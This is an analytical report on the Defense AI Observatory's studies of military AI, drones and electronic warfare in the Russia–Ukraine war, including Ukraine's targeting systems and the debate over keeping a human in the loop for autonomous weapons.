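# The Defense AI Observatory on AI in the Russia–Ukraine War

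## The Observatory and its comparison of four wars before the 2022 invasion

The Defense AI Observatory (DAIO) is a research group at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, one of the German military's two universities. It studies how armed forces around the world use artificial intelligence. Its first study, in 2021, included the fighting that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014, and later studies examined military AI in Russia and in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022.

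### The Observatory and GhostPlay

The Observatory belongs to the university's chair of political theory. It studies how military organizations change, how armed forces fight current wars and may fight future ones, and how new technology affects the defense industry. The Bundeswehr's center for digital and technology research, dtec.bw, funds it through a larger project called GhostPlay. GhostPlay also shapes the group's priorities, as Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky (2021) explain in *Beware the Hype*, the Observatory's first study.

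GhostPlay develops AI that makes tactical decisions in fast air defense battles. In a detailed simulated battlefield, software plays both an attacker trying to knock out air defenses and the crews defending against it. The software learns mostly by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries out actions and adjusts itself according to a reward. The developers combine this with game theory and operations research, the mathematics of planning. They aim to transfer the learned behavior to real conditions and have it keep adapting as those conditions change. When the sensor maker HENSOLDT (2021) announced its part in the project, work was due to finish at the end of 2024, but it has continued past that date. On November 5, 2026, the German company 21strategies presented a maritime offshoot, GhostPlay@SEA, in Berlin, according to *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei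 KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026), a report on the German defense news site hartpunkt. The university took part, along with HENSOLDT, two other arms companies and the firm Borchert Consulting & Research.

That firm belongs to Heiko Borchert, the Observatory's best-known author, who directs the group with Gary S. Schaal. *Heiko Borchert*, a biography published by the Estonian think tank ICDS, describes him as "instrumental in several defence export campaigns" of large European companies. Torben Schütz, a doctoral candidate at the university when the 2021 study appeared, led the work on conflicts. Joseph Verbovszky, who covered the defense industry, had earlier worked for defense companies. The Observatory is a university group, but its co-director's firm is part of the project that funds it. That is a reason to notice when its findings favor the sort of technology GhostPlay builds,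 though not a reason to dismiss them.

Four of the Observatory's publications are relevant to the war, beginning with *Beware the Hype*. Katarzyna Zysk wrote the case study of Russia, *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (June 2023), and Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian technology executive, wrote the one on Ukraine, *Survival of the smartest?* (2024). Both countries also have chapters in *The Very Long Game* (2024), a book of case studies on 25 countries. Later work turned to other subjects. *Thinking before sinking* (2025), by Borchert, Brandlhuber and Dzaack, covers AI tactics for naval combat. The Observatory's detailed account of the war ends in early 2024.

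### A drone under jamming

A few terms recur in all of these studies. Defense AI is any artificial intelligence that armed forces use, from image recognition in a drone to software that helps commanders make decisions. An uncrewed system is an air, land or sea vehicle with nobody aboard, steered remotely by a person or by its own software. "Drone" here means an uncrewed system that flies. A loitering munition circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then destroys itself in the strike. Electronic warfare means jamming, faking or locating an enemy's radio, radar and satellite navigation signals.

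Suppose a crew sends a small drone toward an enemy truck. The crew knows roughly where to look from a situational awareness system, software that merges reports from people, drones, satellites and other sensors into one shared map. The crew finds the truck through the drone's camera and marks it, and image-recognition software starts tracking it from frame to frame. A few hundred meters from the truck, a jammer blocks the radio link and the crew's screen goes blank. An ordinary drone would probably miss, but this one keeps the truck in the center of its picture and steers into it.

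A person approved that attack before the link broke, which satisfies the rule of keeping a human in the loop. If the drone had picked the truck without anyone approving the attack, it would have been a fully autonomous weapon. The software in the example is data-centric AI, which learned to recognize trucks from a large set of images. GhostPlay works on what the Observatory calls context-aware AI, which is supposed to choose whole sequences of actions under uncertainty.

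Guiding a munition through the last few hundred meters to its target is difficult. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a US research group, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition locked onto an armored vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

### Four wars with a reputation

Although *Beware the Hype* is the Observatory's founding study, it covers very little AI. Most of the drones it describes are flown by a pilot at a control station. It examines the earlier question of whether new equipment had changed how armed forces fight.

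Borchert and colleagues compared the Donbas war in eastern Ukraine, the civil wars in Syria and Libya, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. They wanted cases that differed from the counterinsurgency campaigns and foreign interventions of the previous decades. In the Donbas, Russia fought behind separatists and so-called volunteers. In Syria and Libya, Turkey and Russia tested each other within a limited area. Nagorno-Karabakh was a war between two states, with outside help. Borchert and colleagues also chose these wars because other analysts had called them game-changing, a claim they considered greatly exaggerated. They looked mainly at drones, electronic warfare and air defense, and they acknowledge that this focus came from GhostPlay.

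To judge whether anything had changed, the Observatory used the scholar Andrew Ross's definition of military innovation, "change in how militaries prepare for, fight and win wars", and added that the change must contain something unique in concepts and culture, organization or technology that yields an advantage. New technology alone is seldom enough. Armed forces accept a new machine more readily when they can use it in a familiar way, but then they go on fighting as before and the innovation is lost.

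The definition of innovation is inconsistent on the most important case, in which an air force replaces a crewed jet with a drone but keeps the same concept of operations. The main text calls this imitation and adds that the result on the battlefield decides whether it also counts as innovation. A footnote on the same page rules it out as innovation altogether. The inconsistency made little difference for the wars up to 2020, but it matters a good deal for the war that followed.

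The comparison draws on published think tank reports, trade magazines, news stories, a manufacturer's catalogue, and some Twitter posts, along with a background interview with an air defense expert. Such sources are well suited to refuting claims of novelty, since one earlier instance is enough. For example, observers hailed the loitering munitions used over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, but Armenian troops had already faced them there in 2016.

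The comparison is much less useful for explaining why a side won. Azerbaijan in 2020 had capable drones, Turkish advisers, many years of preparation and an opponent relying on Soviet missile systems that nobody had modernized. Four wars are too few to separate the effects of these factors. The study's preferred explanation is "integration", but it has no measure of integration that is independent of the outcome, so a winner will tend to look well integrated. Electronic warfare is also hard to assess because it leaves so little visible evidence. One of the study's most prominent claims about it is Moscow's statement that 36 of 59 American cruise missiles missed a Syrian air base, which the study repeats with a warning that independent evidence is hard to find.

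### The Donbas before 2022

Borchert and colleagues trace the success of the Russian-backed side to three capabilities. In an attack, several drones first observed the same target from different heights. A command system merged their data and issued a strike order, artillery fired at short notice, and armor and infantry followed. Russia used drones this way at Debaltseve, where Ukraine was decisively defeated. The sequence came from Soviet doctrine. The drones gave Russia precision that would otherwise have required aircraft or guided munitions, without sending planes that everybody would have recognized as Russian.

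The second capability was air defense. Russia supplied weapons ranging from shoulder-fired missiles to long-range systems, and Ukraine's air force, which had outdated equipment and poorly trained pilots, stopped flying in support of Ukrainian troops.

The Observatory gives most weight to the third war, electronic warfare. Russian forces disabled some Ukrainian equipment through kill switches installed before the war, and they jammed Ukraine's old military radios. When Ukrainian soldiers switched to commercial radios and mobile phones, the Russians attacked those too, locating the phones and directing artillery at them. They also sent threatening text messages to soldiers' families, which was easier because a Russian company owned the Ukrainian mobile operator. Between 2015 and 2017, Ukraine lost 100 drones to jamming and false satellite navigation signals. The United States delivered 72 Raven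 drones in 2016, and separatist forces immediately jammed them.

Ukraine concluded that it needed more drones. Citizens raised money for them, and the government bought the Bayraktar TB2, an armed Turkish model. The Observatory was doubtful, writing that Ukraine seemed to have bet on a technological solution, while the separatists benefited from using drones, air defense and electronic warfare together. It expected the separatists to hold a significant advantage and saw signs that Russia might escalate, which it did the following February.

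### Old tactics and new numbers

The comparison produced five findings. Armed forces mostly used new equipment with old tactics, integration decided who won, and humans remained crucial. Battlefield video distorted outsiders' judgment, and a new kind of military aid had appeared, which the authors named War as a Service.

The Observatory's comparison describes drones as "the single most overhyped asset" in the four wars. Azerbaijani drones opened the campaign by blinding Armenian air defenses, as crewed jets had done in other wars for decades. Turkey lost between 10 and 15 percent of its armed drones in about three weeks of fighting in early 2020. The celebrated "swarm" that attacked a Russian air base in Syria in 2018 numbered 13 drones, and Russia reportedly brought down six of them by electronic means. Drone attacks also revealed less about the weaknesses of Russia's Pantsir air defense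 vehicles than people thought, because some of those destroyed in Libya were switched off at the time, in shelters or on transporters.

The authors also observed that nobody in these wars had used drones in large numbers, apart from loitering munitions. That has since changed greatly. Baykar, the maker of the TB2, was reportedly building about 90 of them a year. TAF Industries, one of many Ukrainian manufacturers, produces up to 100,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones a month, according to its founder, Oleksandr Yakovenko. FPV drones, whose pilots see through the drone's camera, are small and expendable, while a TB2 costs some $2.5 million, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But an army supplied with hundreds of thousands of drones can use them against single soldiers, which no owner of a few dozen TB2s would attempt.

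Yakovenko says Ukrainian drones caused 90 percent of the Russian army's confirmed combat losses in 2025. He sells drones, which gives him a reason to overstate their share, and "losses" can mean vehicles as well as soldiers. Counting only confirmed losses also favors drones, because a drone films its own strike, while a shell fired at a treeline usually leaves no recording. The true share is likely lower, but it would be below half only if Yakovenko's figure were almost double the true one.

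This counts heavily against the study's doubts about drones, at least as a forecast. Borchert and colleagues could perhaps reply, by the strict wording of their footnote, that a drone dropping a grenade is still only doing the work of a mortar. But the reply fails by the standard of their main text, where results count. It looks weak even on the strict reading if the Australian Army researcher Oleksandra Molloy is right. Her *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* finds that uncrewed systems have reshaped the fighting from the individual soldier up to strategic command, and that they became an important source of Ukraine's edge over Russian forces. Ukraine gained more from its bet on technology than Borchert and colleagues expected, though they did write that nobody had yet exploited the full value of drones.

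### Jamming and integration

The same chapter of the study has aged far better on electronic warfare. It argued that jamming got too little attention because cameras cannot show it, and reported that Russian experts saw jamming as the primary means of countering drones.

Since then, much of the technical contest in Ukraine has been about escaping jamming. One way is to give the drone software for the final approach, as in the example of the truck. A cruder way is to send commands through a fiber-optic cable, many kilometers long, that the drone trails behind it. The spool burdens a small aircraft, but jammers cannot disrupt the signal. Russia has produced such drones on a large scale. In an interview with Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news outlet, Goncharuk judged the cables "far more effective than AI-based targeting", which often failed in unusual situations. The cover photograph of *Lessons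 That Transfer* (2026), a study by Sweijs, Feldhusen and colleagues for the Dutch army, shows a Ukrainian battlefield strewn with the cables.

The study's central explanation was integration. On this view, a drone or a missile launcher is of little use until it belongs to a network that joins sensors, commanders and weapons, and building the network takes more effort than buying the drone. Khalifa Haftar, who failed to conquer Tripoli in 2019 and 2020, had Chinese drones, help from the United Arab Emirates and Russian mercenaries, but no means of integrating them. Azerbaijan at first sent troops in frontal assaults, with heavy losses and little gain. Its ground offensives began to work once drones had worn down the Armenian air defenses and were finding targets for the artillery.

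The war since 2022 broadly supports this, though the evidence is thinner than it is for jamming. Drones have not made artillery unnecessary. In October 2026 Ukraine and NATO were jointly developing two AI models, one to forecast enemy drone operations and the other to help plan artillery fire, according to hartpunkt's *Ukraine und NATO entwickeln gemeinsame KI-Lösungen zur Drohnenabwehr und Feuerunterstützung* (2026). Infantry still has to hold the ground. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defense ministry's AI center, told AP (2026) that AI was becoming essential to the country's survival but that fully integrating it across the battlefield might take several more years.

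Borchert and colleagues wrongly expected large, mature armed forces to manage integration best. They mentioned Ukraine's volunteers and their private supply lines only among "additional notable observations", as a quick way around a slow procurement system. Even in Russia, new drones have tended to start outside the established arms industry, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

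### People, video and War as a Service

None of the four wars showed people sharing command with machines. Borchert and colleagues found human decisions behind every result. Armenia's leaders bought obsolete air defense systems and kept three of their four modern ones at home. According to reports cited in the paper, a quarter of the Armenians called to the front never appeared. In Libya, Turkish engineers improved their drones' software on the spot, while the other side's Chinese drones received no similar support. People relayed information between Russian drones and the artillery's fire control, which did not communicate directly.

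This held for several years after the invasion. In November 2024, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (Bondar 2024) still found that AI use there was experimental and overwhelmingly in supporting roles. The clearest evidence against the finding is a Russian drone called the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2Us found a computer capable of running AI software but no components through which an operator could control the drone. CSIS reports that V2U drones have flown through jammed areas, selected targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate as a group. This makes the V2U a fully autonomous weapon in the sense given above. However, it removes a person only from the final decision and leaves commanders, engineers and recruits about as important as they were. The 2021 finding still holds because it is broad, but that breadth also makes it hard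 to disprove.

The fourth finding concerns "warstreaming", the broadcasting of live footage from the battlefield. Azerbaijan published footage of many drone strikes, which led viewers to believe that drones were invincible. Hardly any such footage came out of the Donbas, and the Observatory concedes that this may have led people to underrate drones there. It expected the advantage of warstreaming to fade as both sides learned to film. It also speculated, and labeled it as speculation, that demand for new images might tempt operators to fly in new ways, for instance in first-person view (FPV) like hobby racers. FPV flying, which few people had pointed to in 2021, did become a signature of the war in Ukraine, though it surely appealed to troops more for its low cost and accuracy than for the pictures.

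The Observatory saw one real novelty, War as a Service, and placed it at the political level. One government lends another a complete fighting package of planners, drones, operators, engineers and training. Turkey did this for Azerbaijan and for the government in Tripoli, and Russia did it for Syria. The recipient appears to be responsible for the operation, so the supplier can partly deny its role, though skillful flying in a published video may reveal it. The recipient can skip years of reform, but the Observatory adds that the supplier then decides how everything works, which may leave the recipient's own forces no more innovative than before.

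The idea describes Nagorno-Karabakh well but Ukraine after 2022 rather poorly. Foreign governments have given Ukraine weapons, training and intelligence, but Ukrainians plan the operations and fly the drones, and Ukrainian companies build many of them. Borchert and colleagues had themselves recognized the model's limits. It had worked for Azerbaijan against a clearly weaker opponent with no comparable backer, but they wrote that if both sides found a supplier, things would most likely be "back to square one".

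## The 2024 case study of Ukraine

Much of Ukraine's work to join drones, sensors and guns into one network began with volunteers, who wrote software at soldiers' request. *Survival of the smartest?*, the Observatory's case study by Goncharuk, follows their projects into government programs up to the end of 2023. It also argues that a strict human-in-the-loop rule would hamper a country defending itself.

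### An author from inside the sector

Goncharuk founded Augmented Pixels, which developed navigation software for drones, robots and augmented-reality glasses. The US chipmaker Qualcomm bought the company in 2022. An online profile, *Vitaliy Goncharuk*, lists several unpaid public roles. He chaired Ukraine's expert committee on AI from 2019 to 2022, advised Oleksii Reznikov, who later became defense minister, and led a working group called "AI + security" from 2022 to 2024. The group very probably belonged to the same committee, because Legal Forum's *Dmytro Chumachenko* mentions a committee subcommittee with a similar name, "AI + Education and Science".

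The study presents the committee's September 2023 recommendations as Ukraine's new defense AI priorities. Drones and robots come first, with software to navigate without GPS, recognize enemy equipment and carry out tasks on their own, followed by disinformation, logistics, mine clearance and cybersecurity. Goncharuk was probably reporting advice he had helped to write, and the first priority includes the field in which he had built his company, though he had sold it by then. Cliffipedia's *Vitaliy Goncharuk*, a biography copied from Wikipedia, credits him with initiating the committee and the committee with developing the national AI concept. That concept, adopted in 2020, is the study's main policy document.

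An insider is a good source on how projects began and who worked with whom, but a weaker one on what the army wanted. Bondar found that most of the committee's members were business people and scientists, and that Ukraine had no long-term strategy for military AI. The priorities are best read as the technology sector's advice to the government.

### From volunteers to state programs

Goncharuk writes that before the invasion, Ukraine had more than 7,000 AI engineers, but its defense industry rarely used AI. State-owned companies dominated the industry and built traditional hardware. In 2022, private companies and volunteers took the lead. They collected data, trained neural networks to recognize weapons, put tracking software into drones and analyzed social media for disinformation, while the state kept producing conventional arms.

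According to Bondar, volunteers gave the army 11 systems for situational awareness and battle management between 2014 and 2022. The military was developing its own official system, Dzvin, but bureaucracy and corruption hindered it, and officers told her it was irrelevant by 2024.

The state became much more active in 2023. The Ministry of Digital Transformation set up Brave1, a platform that assesses and funds new defense technology, and the defense ministry created an accelerator to speed up approvals. The 2024 budget set aside about $1.1 billion for uncrewed systems. By comparison, Brave1 awarded only $1.53 million in 2023, through 84 grants averaging about $18,000, for AI and other technologies. Goncharuk expected grants of up to $250,000 in 2024. By September 2024, Bondar reports, the total had reached 299 grants worth $6.5 million. The grants made after 2023 therefore averaged about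 $23,000, which might pay for a prototype but hardly for a production line.

Goncharuk also reports that the average time needed to certify a drone fell from a year to one or two months. According to Bondar, the accelerator aimed to cut the process from more than two years to about 45 days. The two accounts roughly agree on the new duration, and the improvement is large from either starting point. But certification only allows the military to buy a product, and by 2024 a lack of money was limiting production more than certification was. Bondar put the defense industry's capacity that year at around $20 billion a year and the government's maximum procurement budget at $6 billion. In a survey, 38 percent of defense companies had more than half their capacity idle.

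The study identifies other weaknesses. Developers had built so many systems to so many standards that connecting them was slow. Many AI products were immature, which could raise their long-term running costs. Ministries, charities and companies needed better coordination, and Goncharuk saw a gap between quick fixes for the front and longer-term planning. The government later acted on the first problem. Rozouvan reports in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU* that in August 2025 the defense minister, Denys Shmyhal, announced that Delta would become the only source for all data exchange in the armed forces.

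### From a sighting to an artillery strike

Delta is Ukraine's main situational awareness system. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka started it, and the defense ministry took it over in 2023. Goncharuk describes it briefly, along with two artillery programs, Kropyva and GISArta. Readers can use other accounts to follow a target from one system to the next.

If a reconnaissance drone films a Russian howitzer under trees, the video goes to Vezha, a program connected to Delta. Software flags a probable object, and a person labels it only as precisely as the picture allows, so the label might be "howitzer" or just "unknown", according to Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. That person then publishes it on Delta's map, where other units in the area can see it. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* explains that each marker comes with an image and details of its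 source, so an officer with doubts can contact whoever made the report.

A gun must then be chosen to fire at the target. With Kropyva, artillerymen enter the target's coordinates on a tablet or phone, and the program calculates the aiming data and sends it with the coordinates to the nearest available battery. GISArta takes more factors into account. According to New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023), gun crews mark themselves as available, and an algorithm compares the target's type and position with the range and ammunition of each gun. It might assign a mortar team to fire at soldiers in the open, or several guns in different places to fire at one vehicle.

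After the crew fires, a drone pilot can watch where the shells land and help correct the aim. The target's record then includes the attack. When Méheut and Konovalova (2026) visited command posts for their New York Times article *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, an officer clicked on a howitzer's marker and saw when a unit had first spotted it, how often Ukrainians had attacked it and which units had carried out the attacks.

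The chain is less tidy in practice than in this example. Delta and Kropyva share data but are not fully integrated, and Kropyva and GISArta overlap. Between 90 and 95 percent of artillery units use Kropyva as their main fire control system. Officers told Bondar that it matters more than GISArta, which the Western press made famous.

Estimates of the time saved vary widely, partly because they measure different intervals. Ukraine's deputy defense minister for innovation told Business Insider (2025) that Delta had cut the time from detecting a target to relaying its data from as much as 72 hours to about two minutes. New America gives 30 to 45 seconds as the best case for GISArta, from acquiring a target to assigning a fire mission. The most useful figure, though from only one battalion, covers the time between a unit's report and the first artillery rounds, which determines whether the target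 is still there. The battalion's chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that this interval had shrunk from at least 20 minutes to between three and five.

Very little of this was AI in the period Goncharuk covers. According to Bondar, the volunteers built their early systems without machine learning, and Delta's developers began adding it in 2024. Much of the early gain came from a shared map and quick calculations. Image recognition has since become important. By September 2024, the ministry's Avengers software was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video.

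Goncharuk's boldest claim about Delta is that it played a "pivotal role" in the sinking of the Russian cruiser Moskva in April 2022 by helping commanders assess the situation quickly, for which he cites a single press report. There is better testimony for Delta's use in the defense of Kyiv a few weeks earlier. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of Aerorozvidka, told Méheut and Konovalova that he worked with Delta at a headquarters in the city, looking for weak points in the Russian columns. Honchar has an interest in Delta's reputation, but he was describing his own work.

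### Satellites, radios and microphones

The American company Palantir provided MetaConstellation, software that combines commercial satellite data with classified information from foreign intelligence services. Goncharuk writes that NATO processed such data outside Ukraine and passed the results to the Ukrainian command, which used them for precise long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson. His only source for this is a 2022 article by the columnist David Ignatius. The account is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much the software contributed.

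Primer, another American company, adapted its speech-to-text software to intercepted Russian radio traffic. Goncharuk says this saves analysts many hours of listening, but he gives no error rate, which matters when soldiers are shouting over a bad connection. Griselda, a Ukrainian system, also transcribes intercepts, picks out names and places, and sends the results to Delta, where drone crews can follow up and check them. Its founder told CSIS that it cuts the human labor by 99 percent, but that estimate doesn't show how often the transcripts are wrong either.

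The evidence is better for Zvook, a network of acoustic sensors that detects drones and cruise missiles flying too low for radar to see well. Goncharuk explains that its developers trained it on recordings of most modern Russian weapons. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a later paper by Bondar, each station has microphones, a curved mirror that concentrates sound and a shoebox-sized computer, and costs around $500. It can detect a drone up to 4.8 kilometers away and a cruise missile up to 6.9 kilometers away. Detections typically reach Delta within 12 seconds, and 1.6 percent are false alarms. Air defense crews can therefore hide many radars from Russian attack by leaving them off until Zvook detects a threat.

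A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometers an hour covers 6.9 kilometers in about half a minute, so a single station gives little warning. The benefit comes from having many stations along the missile's route. The network covered about 20,000 square kilometers, roughly 3 percent of Ukraine. CSIS gives no figure for the threats that Zvook misses, which matter at least as much as the false alarms.

The study's most controversial example is the Saker Scout drone, which it covers in a single sentence. Saker had made affordable AI for small businesses, including drone vision for protecting crops. Goncharuk writes that Ukraine uses the Scout for "autonomous target detection and engagement". He doesn't say whether a person approves the target, and the word "autonomous" does little to clarify this, because Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy and, as CSIS found, its military often uses the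 word to mean "uncrewed". Elsewhere he notes that neither Russia nor Ukraine has officially acknowledged deploying fully autonomous weapons that use AI.

### The dispute over the human in the loop

Goncharuk argues that a rule requiring a human in the loop would not hold up in this war, though he thinks its supporters have noble intentions. Human Rights Watch, for example, called in 2020 for a treaty to retain "meaningful human control over the use of force". His objection is to international proposals like this one, since Ukraine had no such law. Bondar reports that the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation did not intend to propose any regulation of defense AI.

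He writes that only two to five seconds pass between identifying a target and engaging it, which is hardly enough for a balanced decision, so human approval risks becoming a formality. This is a good argument against asking for approval in those last seconds, but a much weaker one against asking earlier. A person can decide before launch what kind of target a drone may attack, in which area and for how long, or can pick the individual target while it is still some distance away. CSIS reports that the range at which drones recognize targets has grown from 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat. At 100 kilometers an hour, that lengthens the final approach from about 11 seconds to 36, which is still a short time to tell a soldier from a farmer but long enough for approval to be more than a formality.

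The argument that humans have too little time to approve each attack is far more convincing when the target is a drone. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, plans sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench and launch themselves at incoming FPV drones. Nobody could approve each interception in time. Limits set in advance work well here, because an officer can restrict the sentries to flying objects, over one trench, for one night.

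Goncharuk next argues that keeping a person in control remotely makes each device more expensive, and that Russian jamming cuts the link anyway. He is right that a rule requiring an unbroken connection would make many drones useless. But a person can approve a target without the connection lasting until impact. CSIS describes this process for VGI-9, one of the most widely used targeting systems. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission and flies toward the target area. If jamming starts, a cruise control holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed zone. The pilot then confirms a target by eye and locks on, which satisfies the approval rule, as in the truck example. If the link fails after that, the pilot can't call off the attack if someone walks into the way.

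A drone that loses its link before anyone has found a target is a harder case. The company ZIR's software can be given a mission to find and destroy targets within a set zone without communication. This makes the drone a fully autonomous weapon, with limits on target, area and time taking the place of a person approving each target. How well those limits work as a substitute depends on the place and the software. ZIR's program recognizes tanks and artillery, but also infantry, civilian cars and minivans. A small zone and a short time limit may keep the risk to civilians low around abandoned trenches, but in an inhabited village the same limits would leave the software to distinguish civilians from combatants.

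Goncharuk's best-supported argument is about verification. He argues that no international mechanism can establish whether both sides are keeping a person in the loop, because after a mission it is very hard to tell whether someone piloted the drone or it flew itself. Opinio Juris' *New Article with Lena Trabucco About “Killer Robots” and IHL* (2022) gives the examples of Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher, which could both operate fully autonomously, though it was unclear whether either side had used them that way. Limits set before launch don't help an outsider much, since they are only software settings. The captured Russian V2Us are an exception because they had no operator controls.

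The difficulty of verification is a reason to doubt that an enemy will comply, but an army could still benefit from restraining itself. Commanders can check their own side's missions, and Ukraine already keeps many of the necessary records. In Delta's Mission Control program, drone operators schedule each flight by time, target location and type of mission.

Goncharuk concludes from these arguments that fully autonomous weapons would let a defender work more effectively, and more precisely than with artillery or other conventional weapons. He cites only one source, a text he wrote in 2020, two years before the full-scale invasion. The claim is also in tension with his remark to Euromaidan Press about the failures of AI-based targeting.

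CSIS offers some evidence that he lacked. Its interviewees in the Ukrainian military and industry agreed that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful drone strikes from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. Highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent without it, so ordinary pilots gain the most. These estimates come from people who use or sell the systems, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The figures show that software is good at finishing an attack under jamming. They are almost no evidence of whether it would choose the right target, because a person has chosen the target for most of these drones. Accuracy is also modest, since operators expect to hit a tank somewhere but not necessarily at its weakest point.

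### Partial autonomy in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine has since obtained much of the advantage Goncharuk wanted while keeping human approval. *Ukraine Rolls Out Dozens of AI Systems to Help Its Drones Hit Targets* (Hunder, 2024) reports that by October 2024 Ukraine was using dozens of domestically made AI systems to get drones to their targets through jamming. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, only about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it produced. CSIS found that the technology was not ready for full autonomy and that people still made the decisions to attack.

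Two examples show that the automation was only partial. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all the machines remotely. The long-range Lyutyi drone, reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route on its own, and an operator mainly handles the final approach.

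Ukraine's defense ministry founded its Defense AI Center in March 2026. A month later Tsvok, its head, told AP, "It's not about reaching 100% autonomy, it's about being efficient on the battlefield." He expected that tightly integrated hardware and software could secure front lines within three to five years. Britain's defense ministry helps fund his center, and he spoke while Ukraine sought more Western partners, so he had reason to sound restrained. Still, his description fits CSIS's earlier findings and is more cautious than Goncharuk's case for full autonomy.

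The two men's views are closer on interceptors. Goncharuk listed autonomous systems to fight enemy autonomous systems among Ukraine's aims, partly because he thought Russia might field autonomous robots in large numbers from 2025 or 2026. Tsvok expected wider use of autonomous interceptors in the near term, and The Odessa Journal reports that interceptor drones already use AI to find and strike targets independently.

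Attacks on soldiers still involve a lot of human work. At a command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited in 2026, the screen flashed red around a Russian running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the man's coordinates by hand, and within minutes three drones were in the air. The first drone missed, so the officer sent the location and the video to two other units.

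## The case study of Russia

Goncharuk's forecast that Russia might field autonomous robots in large numbers from 2025 or 2026 depended on Russia's ability to build them. Zysk, a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defense Studies in Oslo, had assessed that ability for the Observatory in 2023. According to *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, Russia's leaders regard defense AI as a necessity, but the country's economy and institutions make it hard to develop.

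### Official plans as evidence

Zysk drew mainly on Russian strategies, speeches, budget figures and state media, along with Western research on Russia. She last consulted most of her online sources in February 2023, so the study covers about the first year of the full-scale war. She then updated it for the Observatory's 2024 book.

Official sources like these are good evidence of what a government wants, because decrees name priorities, deadlines and responsible officials, but they are poor evidence of how weapons perform. For example, the defense ministry's own media group reported in September 2022 that one directorate was following more than 500 projects and planned to complete 222 of them that year. These figures don't show whether any Russian drone became better at finding targets. Many of the important documents are also classified, including a July 2022 concept for weapons that use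 AI. Official sources deserve more trust when they report something embarrassing to the government, such as a budget cut.

Russian military writers distinguish "automation", which covers remotely controlled, automated and semi-autonomous weapons, from "intellectualization", which means adding machine learning and related methods so that a system can adapt, teach itself and make decisions in changing situations. Russia has far more experience with automation. A Russian news site has said that even the Granit, an anti-ship missile introduced in 1983, uses AI algorithms. A claim that a Russian weapon "has AI" may therefore mean little more than that it follows rules engineers set in advance.

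### Two motives and a state-led model

Zysk found two motives for Russia's interest in AI. First, Russian leaders hope to narrow the gap with Western armed forces. They accept that matching the United States and NATO weapon for weapon would take too long with their limited resources, and they expect new technology to bring an advantage sooner. Second, they fear that adversaries with better AI could exploit new vulnerabilities, upset the strategic balance or even win a conflict before it had openly begun. Losses in Ukraine strengthened the first motive. In 2022 Putin told the defense ministry's leaders that the most effective weapons worked fast and almost automatically, and he wanted information from drones to reach every soldier soon.

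These motives also explain Russia's ambiguous position on fully autonomous weapons. Officially, Russia considers the loss of meaningful human control unacceptable. But it opposes any binding treaty, and in July 2022 it told the UN that these weapons were free of human weaknesses such as panic and revenge. Its code of AI ethics is voluntary and covers only civilian uses. Zysk thought ethical limits were unlikely to have much effect on Russian military AI.

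The Russian state chooses, pays for and coordinates most of the country's defense AI work. The Advanced Research Foundation, created in 2012, develops risky projects such as the Marker ground robot. ERA, a military research campus on the Black Sea, opened in 2018 and employs conscripts with scientific training. Sberbank, the largest state-owned bank, helped draft the national AI strategy that Putin signed in 2019. The defense ministry created an AI department in 2021.

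Zysk sees one real advantage in this model, which is that support from the top can overcome the armed forces' conservatism. But officials tend to select projects for political reasons, and corruption, red tape and weak intellectual property rights discourage inventors. The foundation's annual budget was also small, at 3.8 billion rubles (about €90 million) in 2013, and it later fell to 3.4 billion. In 2022, DARPA, the comparable American agency, had about 40 times the foundation's 2013 budget. Russia was imitating the American practice of drawing on civilian industry, but Zysk found no sign that its leaders had considered how different their political and legal system was from that of the United States.

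### Claimed uses in command, electronic warfare and drones

The study lists many uses of AI, most of them based on claims by officials or the Russian press. In command, the National Defense Management Center reportedly uses AI to select and analyze information. A newer system, ISBU, is meant to suggest courses of action to commanders, and Russia reportedly first tested it in a 2019 exercise. In electronic warfare, the Bylina system collects large amounts of data and uses AI to decide which signals to jam first. Russia was also working on more than 100 types of uncrewed systems, at stages from early research to deployment.

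Russian military assessments cited in CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* suggest that some of these claims are more plausible than others. The assessments rate technologies on a nine-level readiness scale, where the highest levels mean that a technology works in practice. Computer vision and signal analysis reach levels six to nine. Language processing is only at levels one to three, the stage of early experiments, although commanders and their staffs spend more than 55 percent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents. Software that recognizes a tank or sorts radio signals is therefore believable, but a system that gives commanders useful advice, as ISBU is meant to, looks much further off.

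Zysk added two loitering munitions in her 2024 update. ZALA Aero, a manufacturer with ties to the Kalashnikov arms group, claims that its KUB-LA can select and attack targets with AI. According to a 2022 Forbes article she cites, ZALA's Lancet-3 should be able to find and destroy a target without human guidance, and return if it finds none. She describes what the designers intend and gives no combat evidence for either claim.

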